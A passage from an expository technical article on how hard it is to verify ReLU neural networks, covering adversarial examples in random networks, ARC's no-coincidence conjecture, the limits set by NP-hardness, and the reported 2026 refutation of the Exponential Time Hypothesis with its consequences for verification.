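Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses this activation function in practice, and the learning rate is so high that training keeps overshooting. They sketch a more ordinary design, in which each memory weight starts at a peak of the error and a slight push sends it to one side or the other, but they do not prove that it works. Using ReLUs would require a further change to the construction. A ReLU that is off has a gradient of 0, as the protected neurons do, but it outputs 0, while the gates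 require protected neurons that output 2.

The construction also relies on taking one example at a time. *Full gradient descent* averages the gradient over all possible inputs. Abbe and Sandon prove that with a tiny amount of noise in each step, this method cannot learn parities, although other algorithms learn them easily. A parity is the product of a hidden subset of an input's coordinates, each of which is 1 or −1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient contains almost no information about which one is correct.

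That result gives little protection against an adversary because it assumes an average over all 2ⁿ inputs. An adversary could instead supply a short list of examples that each have a large effect on the gradient.

### Random starting weights

If the starting weights are random, an adversary could label examples with the outputs of a constructed network and hope that training reproduces its function. An approximate copy would be enough. For Soltanalian's network for m clauses, the query has the same answer if the copy's output differs from the original's by less than m/60 at every permitted input.

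The function is not too complicated for gradient descent to learn. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, the expression

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)/8

is 1 when the clause (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) is false and 0 otherwise. Counting the true clauses therefore requires only products of at most three inputs. According to Abbe and Sandon, full gradient descent with suitable starting weights can learn a random product of k inputs exactly when k stays bounded as the number of inputs grows.

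The obstacle is that the copy must be accurate at every permitted input, while guarantees about learning usually concern average accuracy. With 50 variables, a network that is wrong on one assignment in a billion is wrong on about a million of them, and the only satisfying assignment could be among these. Training also cannot always find the weights that fit the data best, because that problem, as Wurm notes, is ∃ℝ-complete and therefore at least NP-hard.

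### Ordinary data

In an ordinary training recipe, the data come from photographs, sensors or simulations and are not designed to encode a formula. If only the size of the network and the random seed vary, an adversary can choose little besides the permitted inputs and the property to be verified. For some tasks, those choices might still be enough to make verification hard.

Suppose engineers train a network to check solutions to 3-SAT. Each training example is a random formula and an assignment, labelled by whether the assignment satisfies the formula. Nothing in this training is designed to make verification hard. But if the network were correct on every input of zeros and ones, someone could fix the inputs that describe a formula and ask whether any assignment makes the network output "true". Answering that question would solve 3-SAT for that formula. The argument requires perfect accuracy,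 which training rarely provides. For an image classifier, there is no obvious way to encode a formula in a small box of inputs around a photograph.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no theorem about how hard it is to verify networks that gradient descent produces from random starting weights and ordinary data. Wurm's September 2026 results classify many properties of a given neural network, but do not consider how it got its weights. A theorem about training would also need a mathematical definition of ordinary data, and researchers have not agreed on one.

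### Networks before training

Mathematicians can prove much more about networks with random weights, which is where training usually starts. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, k ReLUs and the output

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x)

Each aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random, and the weights in wⱼ are Gaussian with variance 1/d. The input x has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The query is whether the output keeps the same sign at every input within Euclidean distance r of x.

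For typical random weights, both the output at x and the length of the gradient there are around 0.7. The gradient also hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear in that range. To bring the output to 0, it is enough to move a distance of

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output. This distance is typically about 1, and a slightly longer step changes the sign. With 1,000 inputs, x has a length of about 32, so the violating input is only about 3% away.

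Suppose the network has 1,000 inputs and 100,000 ReLUs, and r is 1. A typical step of length 1 switches only about 1% of the ReLUs, so the output stays close to a straight line. However, a ReLU is unstable if its total at x lies between about −1 and 1, which is true of 68% of them, or about 68,000. A verifier that measured difficulty by the number of unstable neurons would therefore rate this query as very difficult.

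### Which radii a gradient step settles

A gradient step resolves the query when r is large enough for the step to reach a violating input. If the step fails, which is unlikely when r is large, the verifier can run a complete search.

At smaller radii the query is probably safe, but a complete verifier needs proof. One simple method uses the fact that within distance r, the total of ReLU j changes by at most r‖wⱼ‖. If its total at x is tⱼ, the ReLU can depart from a straight line by at most r‖wⱼ‖ − |tⱼ|, and not at all if this number is negative. The output therefore keeps its sign if

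|f(x)| > r‖∇f(x)‖ + (1/√k) · Σⱼ max(0, r‖wⱼ‖ − |tⱼ|)

The last term averages about 0.4r²√k. For the network with 100,000 ReLUs, the condition holds up to a radius of about 0.07 if the output and the gradient both have size 0.7.

| Radius r | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 0.07 | safe | the simple bound proves it |
| about 0.07 to about 1 | almost certainly safe | near-linearity, but no proof from the simple bound |
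| above about 1 | unsafe | a gradient step finds a violating input |

The theorem by Bubeck and colleagues does not close the gap in the middle, because it holds for nearly all random networks, while a complete verifier must be right about the particular network it receives. Tighter relaxations can extend the provable range, but the theorem does not show how far. The middle range also widens slowly as the network grows, since the radius that the simple bound can prove shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/4).

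The theorem also limits width: for ReLUs, k must exceed d by a factor of about log² d but stay well below exponential in d. In 2020, Daniely and Schacham had already covered networks with far fewer ReLUs than inputs, using several gradient steps. Widths close to d and exponential widths remained open. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for other activation functions.

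*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers. A step of relative length about 1/√d still changes the sign, although the constant factor grows exponentially with depth. The proof needs very wide layers. For two hidden layers, it requires at least about 10¹⁸⁹⁰ neurons per layer, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. It therefore describes what happens in the limit and does not cover any network that people could build. However, Bubeck and colleagues observed the same effect in experiments with deeper networks of realistic size.

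Bartlett and colleagues prove that very deep random networks, by contrast, have at least some fixed probability of computing a nearly constant function if the number of layers grows polynomially with the number of inputs. When this happens, a gradient step finds no violating input because there are none nearby.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Training can remove the easiest violations. In earlier experiments cited by Bubeck and colleagues, training on adversarial examples made networks fairly resistant to a single gradient step, though attacks with several steps still succeeded. Even when every attack fails, the verifier must still prove the network safe, and the search for a proof sometimes timed out on Kaulen's robustly trained image classifiers.

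### The no-coincidence conjecture

A trained network that is safe where almost every random network fails must have some special structure. If that structure always had a short description, a verifier might be able to use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, proposed a conjecture of this kind in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect to find an explanation.

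The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which are built from logic gates that never merge two different inputs into one output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Checking P is a verification query on a circuit instead of a network, where inputs ending in n zeros are permitted, outputs ending in n zeros are bad, and P means "safe".

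There are 2²ⁿ permitted inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving a bad output, so the chance that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 bad outputs, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. ARC conjectures that a polynomial-time checker exists that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

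- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether P holds is coNP-hard. The proof of this is short. Given a circuit C with n inputs, build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It changes nothing if C(x) is true, and flips every bit of z if C(x) is false. When z is all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when C(x) is true. Property P therefore holds exactly when no input makes C true. (The post's footnote has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable".)

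Even if the conjecture is true, the advice does not prove safety. Some circuits leave their first n bits alone and scramble the rest. For these circuits, only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits matter, so the chance that P holds rises to about 1/e, or 37%. The checker has to accept every such circuit that has property P, but it may be able to detect only the untouched bits. It might then also accept the other 63%, which are unsafe.

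Applying the idea to trained networks also requires a property that is rare enough. ARC chose P because we would not expect any circuit to have it by chance. Robustness around one input is much less rare. In the near-linear picture, about three in a thousand random networks with one hidden layer keep their sign up to a radius of 3, so a network can do so without any special reason. ARC is more interested in a different property, that a trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random one does.

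### Evidence, objections and progress in 2026

The discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* reports some evidence for the principle. ARC first tried a simpler setting, graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. The corresponding statement is true for these graphs, but for reasons ARC found relatively uninteresting. ARC also randomly generated small reversible circuits with property P, and each had an obvious structure that explained the property. This may not hold for larger circuits.

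Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, as ARC acknowledges in the same discussion. One commenter objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so some coincidences may have no short explanation. ARC replied that the advice only has to distinguish the circuit from random ones and need not be a proof. The commenter answered that any fixed system of informal arguments would also miss some cases.

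Another commenter argued that nobody could exhibit a counterexample, because proving that a family of circuits has property P would take one finite proof, which could then serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. ARC pointed out that an indirect disproof is still possible. It would show that every checker fails on some circuit, but wouldn't identify the circuit.

Others asked why the figure should be 99%. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, so the exact percentage may not matter much. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

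No proof or disproof appears to have come out by December 2026. ARC has turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. By 2026, ARC had an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. The algorithm is more efficient than sampling when averaged over random weights. Verification, however, concerns the worst input rather than the average one, and trained weights are not random. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of a network with learned structure.

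Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some ordinary-looking networks have properties that no efficient check of the finished weights can reveal. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In terms of the recipe problem, the checker would receive the history of the weights as well as their final values. Anyone with the recipe can reproduce that history by rerunning the training, but there may be no efficient way to recover it from the final weights alone.

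## What the theorems rule out, before and after October 2026

If P ≠ NP, no single verifier answers every query about every ReLU network correctly in polynomial time. The theorems don't rule out a verifier that is slow on some queries, answers "unknown" to some, or accepts only some networks.

| Goal | Do the theorems exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A polynomial-time complete verifier for all ReLU networks | yes, if P ≠ NP |
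| The same for all one-hidden-layer networks, or for all networks with one input and four neurons per layer | yes, if P ≠ NP |
| A polynomial-time estimate of every network's largest output within a fixed factor | yes, if P ≠ NP |
| A short proof for every safe query | yes, if NP ≠ coNP |
| A complete verifier that is fast on trained networks | no |
| A fast verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" | no |
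| A training method whose networks are easy to verify | no |
| Fast verification of networks with very few unstable neurons | no, checking every pattern achieves it |
| A short proof of safety for one particular network | no |

### Slow queries and unanswered queries

Adding a time limit to a complete verifier makes it fast but incomplete, because it answers "unknown" when the time runs out. A fast incomplete verifier becomes complete if it checks every activation pattern whenever it would have answered "unknown". The important measure for both is how many queries must be slow or go unanswered.

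If P ≠ NP, no polynomial bounds the number of queries of each length on which a complete verifier is slow. Suppose a verifier were slow on at most p(s) queries of each length s, where p is a polynomial. Adding a ReLU with an output weight of 0 and an arbitrary bias changes a query but not its answer, and a bias with r binary digits gives 2ʳ variants of equal length. If r is a suitable multiple of log s, there are more variants than slow queries of that length, so the verifier must be fast on at least one variant. Running it on all of them with a time limit would then answer every query in polynomial time. Albert Meyer and Michael Paterson proved in 1979 that, unless P = NP, no NP-complete problem has an algorithm that is slow on only polynomially many instances of each length.

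The slow queries can still be extremely rare. There are about 2ˢ queries of length s, and if 2^(√s) of them were slow, the number of slow queries would grow faster than any polynomial in s. For queries of a million bits, that would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ slow queries out of about 2^(1,000,000).

Statistical guarantees are also unaffected. If at least 0.1% of the permitted inputs violated a property, the chance that 4,600 random inputs would all miss the violations is only about 1%. This calculation works for any network, constructed or trained, but it does not rule out rarer violations, so it does not answer the query.

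### Choosing an easy network

The theorems cover ReLU networks in general, but a developer needs only one network that does the job. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that every continuous function on a bounded region has a close ReLU network approximation for which simple bounds, computed neuron by neuron, are nearly exact. Every such function therefore has an approximating network that is easy to verify, although that network may be enormous.

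NP-hardness limits how quickly we can find such networks. The largest output of the one-hidden-layer 3-SAT network is n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least ⅓ lower if it is not. Suppose a fast procedure could replace this network with one whose outputs differ from the original's by at most 0.1 and for which simple bounds are accurate to within 0.1. The computed upper bound would be at least n/2 − 0.1 for a satisfiable formula and at most about n/2 − 0.13 for an unsatisfiable one, so we could use the procedure to solve 3-SAT quickly. If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can turn every network into an easy one that computes nearly the same function.

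This limit does not apply to training, which does not have to preserve a given function. A developer can accept slightly different outputs or somewhat lower accuracy to get a network that a verifier can handle.

### A proof from the developer

A developer can also supply a proof of safety along with the network, so that users only have to check it. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz described a verifier that produces such proofs in 2022. The network with two ReLUs at the beginning, for which the property was y ≤ 1, shows what a proof can look like:

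- Both ReLUs off: y = 0.
- Only h₁ on: y = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 1.
- Only h₂ on: y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
- Both on: y = 2x₁ − 1. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 1.

The checker only has to multiply and add inequalities. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear programs, guarantees that every case of a safe query has a line of this kind. The proof's length therefore depends mainly on the number of cases, and a good proof covers many activation patterns with one line.

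If NP ≠ coNP, no format for such proofs gives every safe query a short proof. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. Even when a short proof exists, finding it may take a long time.

These limits also concern the worst case over networks. A developer who cannot find a proof for one network can train another, perhaps with an objective that favors stable neurons, and release only a network with a proof.

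### Two mistaken conclusions

The theorems do not show that real networks are among the hard ones, so the common conclusion that verifying them is hopeless does not follow from NP-hardness. Even a stronger kind of hardness can be harmless in practice. Compilers for languages such as OCaml work out the type of every expression in a program. Around 1990, researchers proved that this problem is complete for exponential time in the core of such languages, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P = NP. The compilers are usually fast anyway, because programmers rarely write the nested definitions that cause exponential growth.

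The pessimistic conclusion is more reasonable when someone else chooses the network. A company that promises to verify any customer's network in polynomial time cannot keep that promise if P ≠ NP. An auditor may face a similar problem, because a developer could hide a fault by submitting a network that is hard to verify. The auditor can avoid this by rejecting any network submitted without a proof.

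The theorems are relevant even though the hard networks are contrived, because a contrived network can be a counterexample to a proposed explanation of why trained networks are easy to verify. If it has the property the explanation relies on and is still hard to verify, that property cannot be the whole reason.

| Proposed reason | Hard networks with the same property |
|---|---|
| They have only one hidden layer | the 3-SAT network with 2n + m ReLUs |
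| The query permits only a tiny box around one input | the Positive Cut network |
| Their weights are small and need not be exact | Soltanalian's noisy networks |
| They have only one input | the networks built with the fractal gadget |

Trained networks may still be easy to verify for other reasons. Verification is fast when very few neurons are unstable. It is also fast, at least in theory, when the number of inputs and layers is small and fixed. Any proof that trained networks are easy to verify must use a property like these, which the networks in the hardness proofs lack.

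The contrived inputs on which the simplex method is slow were useful in the same way, because they showed that its speed in practice needed an explanation.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial running times, but it does not rule out algorithms much faster than exhaustive search. For example, 3-SAT could have an algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps for n variables. With 10,000 variables, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2^(10,000) for exhaustive search.

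The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, would rule this out. It states that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. In the summer of 2026, the best proved running time was about 1.307ⁿ, or 2^(0.386n). If ETH holds, researchers could still lower the 0.386, but never below ε.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes ETH, found by one of its AI models, and Anthropic independently released another the same month. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for 3-SAT as

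2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Both algorithms even count the satisfying assignments. OpenAI also had a computer check its proof with the program Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the checked version has a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute ETH.

The factor multiplying n in the exponent eventually falls below every positive constant, but very slowly. If we set the unspecified constant to 1, the factor is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, about 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 for n = 2^(10,000).

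*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting problem into one sum. There are K nodes, every two joined by an edge, and each edge carries a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its edges. The sum has one term for each setting of all the strings, and each term is the product of the K matching table entries. Roughly, each node represents a group of clauses, and its table contains 1 where those clauses are true and 0 elsewhere, so the sum counts the satisfying assignments.

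If the edges carry B bits in total, adding up the terms one by one takes about 2ᴮ steps. The new algorithm rewrites parts of the sum as combinations of simpler sums, some with minus signs, then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method again. Each further level squares K and divides the exponent by about √2. Since squaring K doubles log K, the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. The extra log log n factor comes from handling formulas with many clauses. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the running time is 2^(O(n/√log n)).

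None of this settles P versus NP, because the new running times are still far above every polynomial.

### Which results still stand

All but one of the limits on verification in the next table depend on an unproved assumption. The refutation's effect on each result depends on which assumption, if any, the result uses. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that proving such limits without assumptions is far beyond current techniques, at least for general computers.

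| Result | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time complete verifier, even for one hidden layer or four neurons per layer | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No polynomial-time approximation of the largest output within any factor | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No short proof for every safe query | NP ≠ coNP | unaffected |
| No verifier that is fast on noisy copies of every network | NP not contained in BPP | unaffected |
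| No running time f(d) · sᶜ for networks with d inputs, even with one hidden layer | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected, but ETH no longer supports the assumption |
| Listing all regions, in about nʰᵈ steps for h hidden layers, is essentially optimal | ETH | support lost, though no much faster method is known |
| The longer running times that Weng and colleagues excluded for approximating robustness | ETH | support lost |
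| No polynomial-time method for repeated networks when the time limit is in binary | none | unaffected |

FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, so FPT ≠ W[1] means that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which was a reason to believe the assumption before October 2026. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, notes that researchers had also asked whether the converse holds. If it did, the refutation of ETH would give Clique a fixed-parameter algorithm, and W[1]-hardness would no longer be evidence that verification lacks one. But nobody has proved the converse, and the obvious way of writing Clique as a 3-SAT formula does not produce such an algorithm.

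The claim about listing regions is the one that most clearly loses its support. Under ETH, finding a clique of k vertices among n takes at least about n^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0. The clique network of Froese and colleagues has only about k inputs, so a verifier whose running-time exponent grew more slowly than the number of inputs would find cliques faster than this bound allows. Without ETH, the argument lacks the lower bound for Clique that it starts from. The reduction is still correct, so any other assumption that implies the same bound would restore the result.

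### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption. In 1990, Stearns and Hunt measured a problem's difficulty by its *power index*, the infimum of the values α for which some algorithm solves instances of length L in about 2^(L^α) steps. Their *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH) is that satisfiability, for formulas with clauses of any length, has power index 1. In other words, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves it in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps.

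The new algorithms divide the exponent by roughly √log n, which is not enough to refute SH. Refuting it would require dividing the exponent by a fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, and any such power exceeds every power of log n for large enough n.

Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. They also give a rule for carrying the limit over to other problems. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into an instance of size N, where N is at most about (n + m)ᵇ. Under SH, no algorithm for the new problem then takes only

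2^(O(N^(1/b − ε)))

steps, times a polynomial in the length of the instance, for any ε > 0.

Their paper does not apply this rule to neural networks, but the application is short. The 3-SAT network with one hidden layer has N = 2n + m ReLUs. This is at most 2(n + m), so b = 1. Therefore, if SH is true, no complete verifier for one-hidden-layer networks runs in

2^(O(N^(1−ε)))

steps, times a polynomial in the length of the query. Going through all activation patterns takes about 2ᴺ steps, so SH allows only modest improvements on exhaustive search. A running time of 2^(N^0.99) would contradict it, while 2^(N/1,000) or 2^(N/√log N) would not. ETH had excluded the last of these as well. Since every ReLU in the 3-SAT network is unstable, the same limit applies if N counts only the unstable neurons.

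If we measure the query by its file length L, the limit depends on how the file stores the weights. A file that lists only the nonzero weights has a length roughly proportional to n + m, so b is still 1. A file that stores the full weight matrix has n(2n + m) entries, most of them 0, so b = 2 and SH excludes only 2^(L^(1/2 − ε)). SH also gives a weaker result for networks with four neurons per layer, because their construction reads all n variables again for each of the m clauses, which makes the number of neurons grow roughly in proportion to nm.

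SH also restores part of the result about listing regions. The following argument does not come from either paper, but it combines their methods. Let t = n + m:

1. Divide the clauses into √t groups of at most about √t clauses each.
2. For each group, list every assignment to its variables that makes all its clauses true. A group has at most about 3√t variables, so the list has at most about 2^(3√t) entries.
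3. Make each entry a vertex, give each group its own color, and join two vertices of different colors if they agree on all the variables they share.

A clique with one vertex of each color then corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The clique network for this graph has d inputs, where d is about √t, and the query has length s = 2^(O(√t)). A verifier that took s^(d^(1−ε)) steps would solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(t^(1−ε/2))) steps, which would contradict SH. So under SH, the exponent of s for one hidden layer cannot be d^0.99, although it might be d/√log d.

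A similar argument extends the noise theorem to longer running times. Håstad's theorem makes the formula much longer, but Irit Dinur's 2007 result creates a gap while increasing the length only by a factor of a power of log t. Her gap is a smaller fraction of the clauses, so the network tolerates less noise, but this amount does not shrink as the network grows. If SH also holds for randomized algorithms, no complete verifier has an expected running time of 2^(O(N^(1−ε))) on noisy copies of every network.

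### Other replacements and doubts

SH is too coarse to separate running times whose exponents differ by a factor of only log n, so some results need another assumption. Szeider has proposed one based on a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid. The problem is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. There are kᵏ = 2^(k log k) ways to choose the vertices, and the *k × k Clique Hypothesis* states that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(o(k log k)) time.

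According to Molter, this hypothesis implies that the exponent for ordinary Clique must grow in proportion to the clique size. To see why, we can divide the k rows into q groups. Each group has k^(k/q) selections, and choosing one per group is a clique problem with q colors. For example, with 100 rows and 10 groups, each group has 10²⁰ selections. If the exponent for finding q-vertex cliques grew more slowly than q, we could solve this larger problem faster than the hypothesis allows, provided q grows slowly with k. Together with the clique network, the hypothesis would fully restore the old limit for verification with one hidden layer.

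These assumptions have a much shorter history as foundations for lower bounds than ETH had. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether the 3-SAT version of SH is reasonable. Brunner and colleagues also consider what would remain if SH failed. If someone found a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps, researchers could still assume that the power index is above 0. If that assumption also failed, satisfiability might have an algorithm that takes about 2^((log L)²) steps on a formula of length L, and verification could still be NP-hard and not solvable in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would take about 2³⁹⁷ steps on a formula of length one million.

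### Why the new algorithms do not speed up verifiers

The hardness proofs turn formulas into networks. To use a 3-SAT algorithm as a verifier, we have to turn the network into a formula instead, which makes the problem much larger.

One of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. If each weight has 32 binary digits, about 16 of them are 1s, so multiplying by it takes about 16 additions of 32-bit numbers. That is 512 one-bit additions, each of which adds at least two variables to the formula, one for the sum and one for the carry. The whole network therefore needs roughly 13 million variables. The new algorithms take time nearly exponential in this number, while checking all the activation patterns involves only 2³⁰⁰ cases.

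The problem also affects computations other than multiplication. The usual way to write a t-step computation as a 3-SAT formula produces about t log t variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) point out in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that the extra log t factor cancels the gain. With t log t variables, the new time bound for formulas with few clauses becomes 2^(O(t√log t)), which is worse than trying every possible certificate.

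They found a way around this. They divide the computation into short segments and write each as a separate circuit, which avoids most of the log t factor. The circuits have to match where one segment passes data to another, and this depends on how the machine moves along its tapes, so the method tries every possible pattern of movement. By using a stronger form of the new algorithms that works directly on circuits, they obtain a running time of

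2^(O(t/√log t))

for every problem whose certificates a program can check in t steps.

Even this does not help with verification, because t includes the time to solve the linear program that checks an activation pattern. Just reading 13,000 weights of 32 bits each takes about 416,000 steps. If the unspecified constant is 1, the exponent is at least about 96,000, compared with 300 for checking every pattern.

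The constructed networks are an exception in theory. Anyone who recognizes a 3-SAT network can read the formula from its weights and apply the new algorithm to the formula. For very large formulas, this is faster than any method known before October 2026.

However, "very large" here means larger than any formula that could exist, since the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin calculated the *crossover point* of Anthropic's algorithm, the formula size above which its proved time bound is better than those of the best earlier algorithms. After several improvements to the analysis, his estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. For counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with only as many clauses as variables, the crossover point is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

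Better constants alone would not make the method practical. Majdoddin proves a lower bound of 1/log₂ K on the exponent, measured per bit on the edges, for a class of algorithms that arrange the nodes in grids before merging them, as Anthropic's does. To beat the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT, the exponent must be on the order of 10⁻⁴, so log₂ K must be in the thousands. He estimates that no algorithm in this class can gain anything on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

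OpenAI's algorithm does not belong to this class, but its crossover points are even larger. Its main version is the same as exhaustive search below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. Majdoddin argues that a usable algorithm based on Anthropic's approach would need a way of merging nodes that no known construction provides, and that even this might not be enough.
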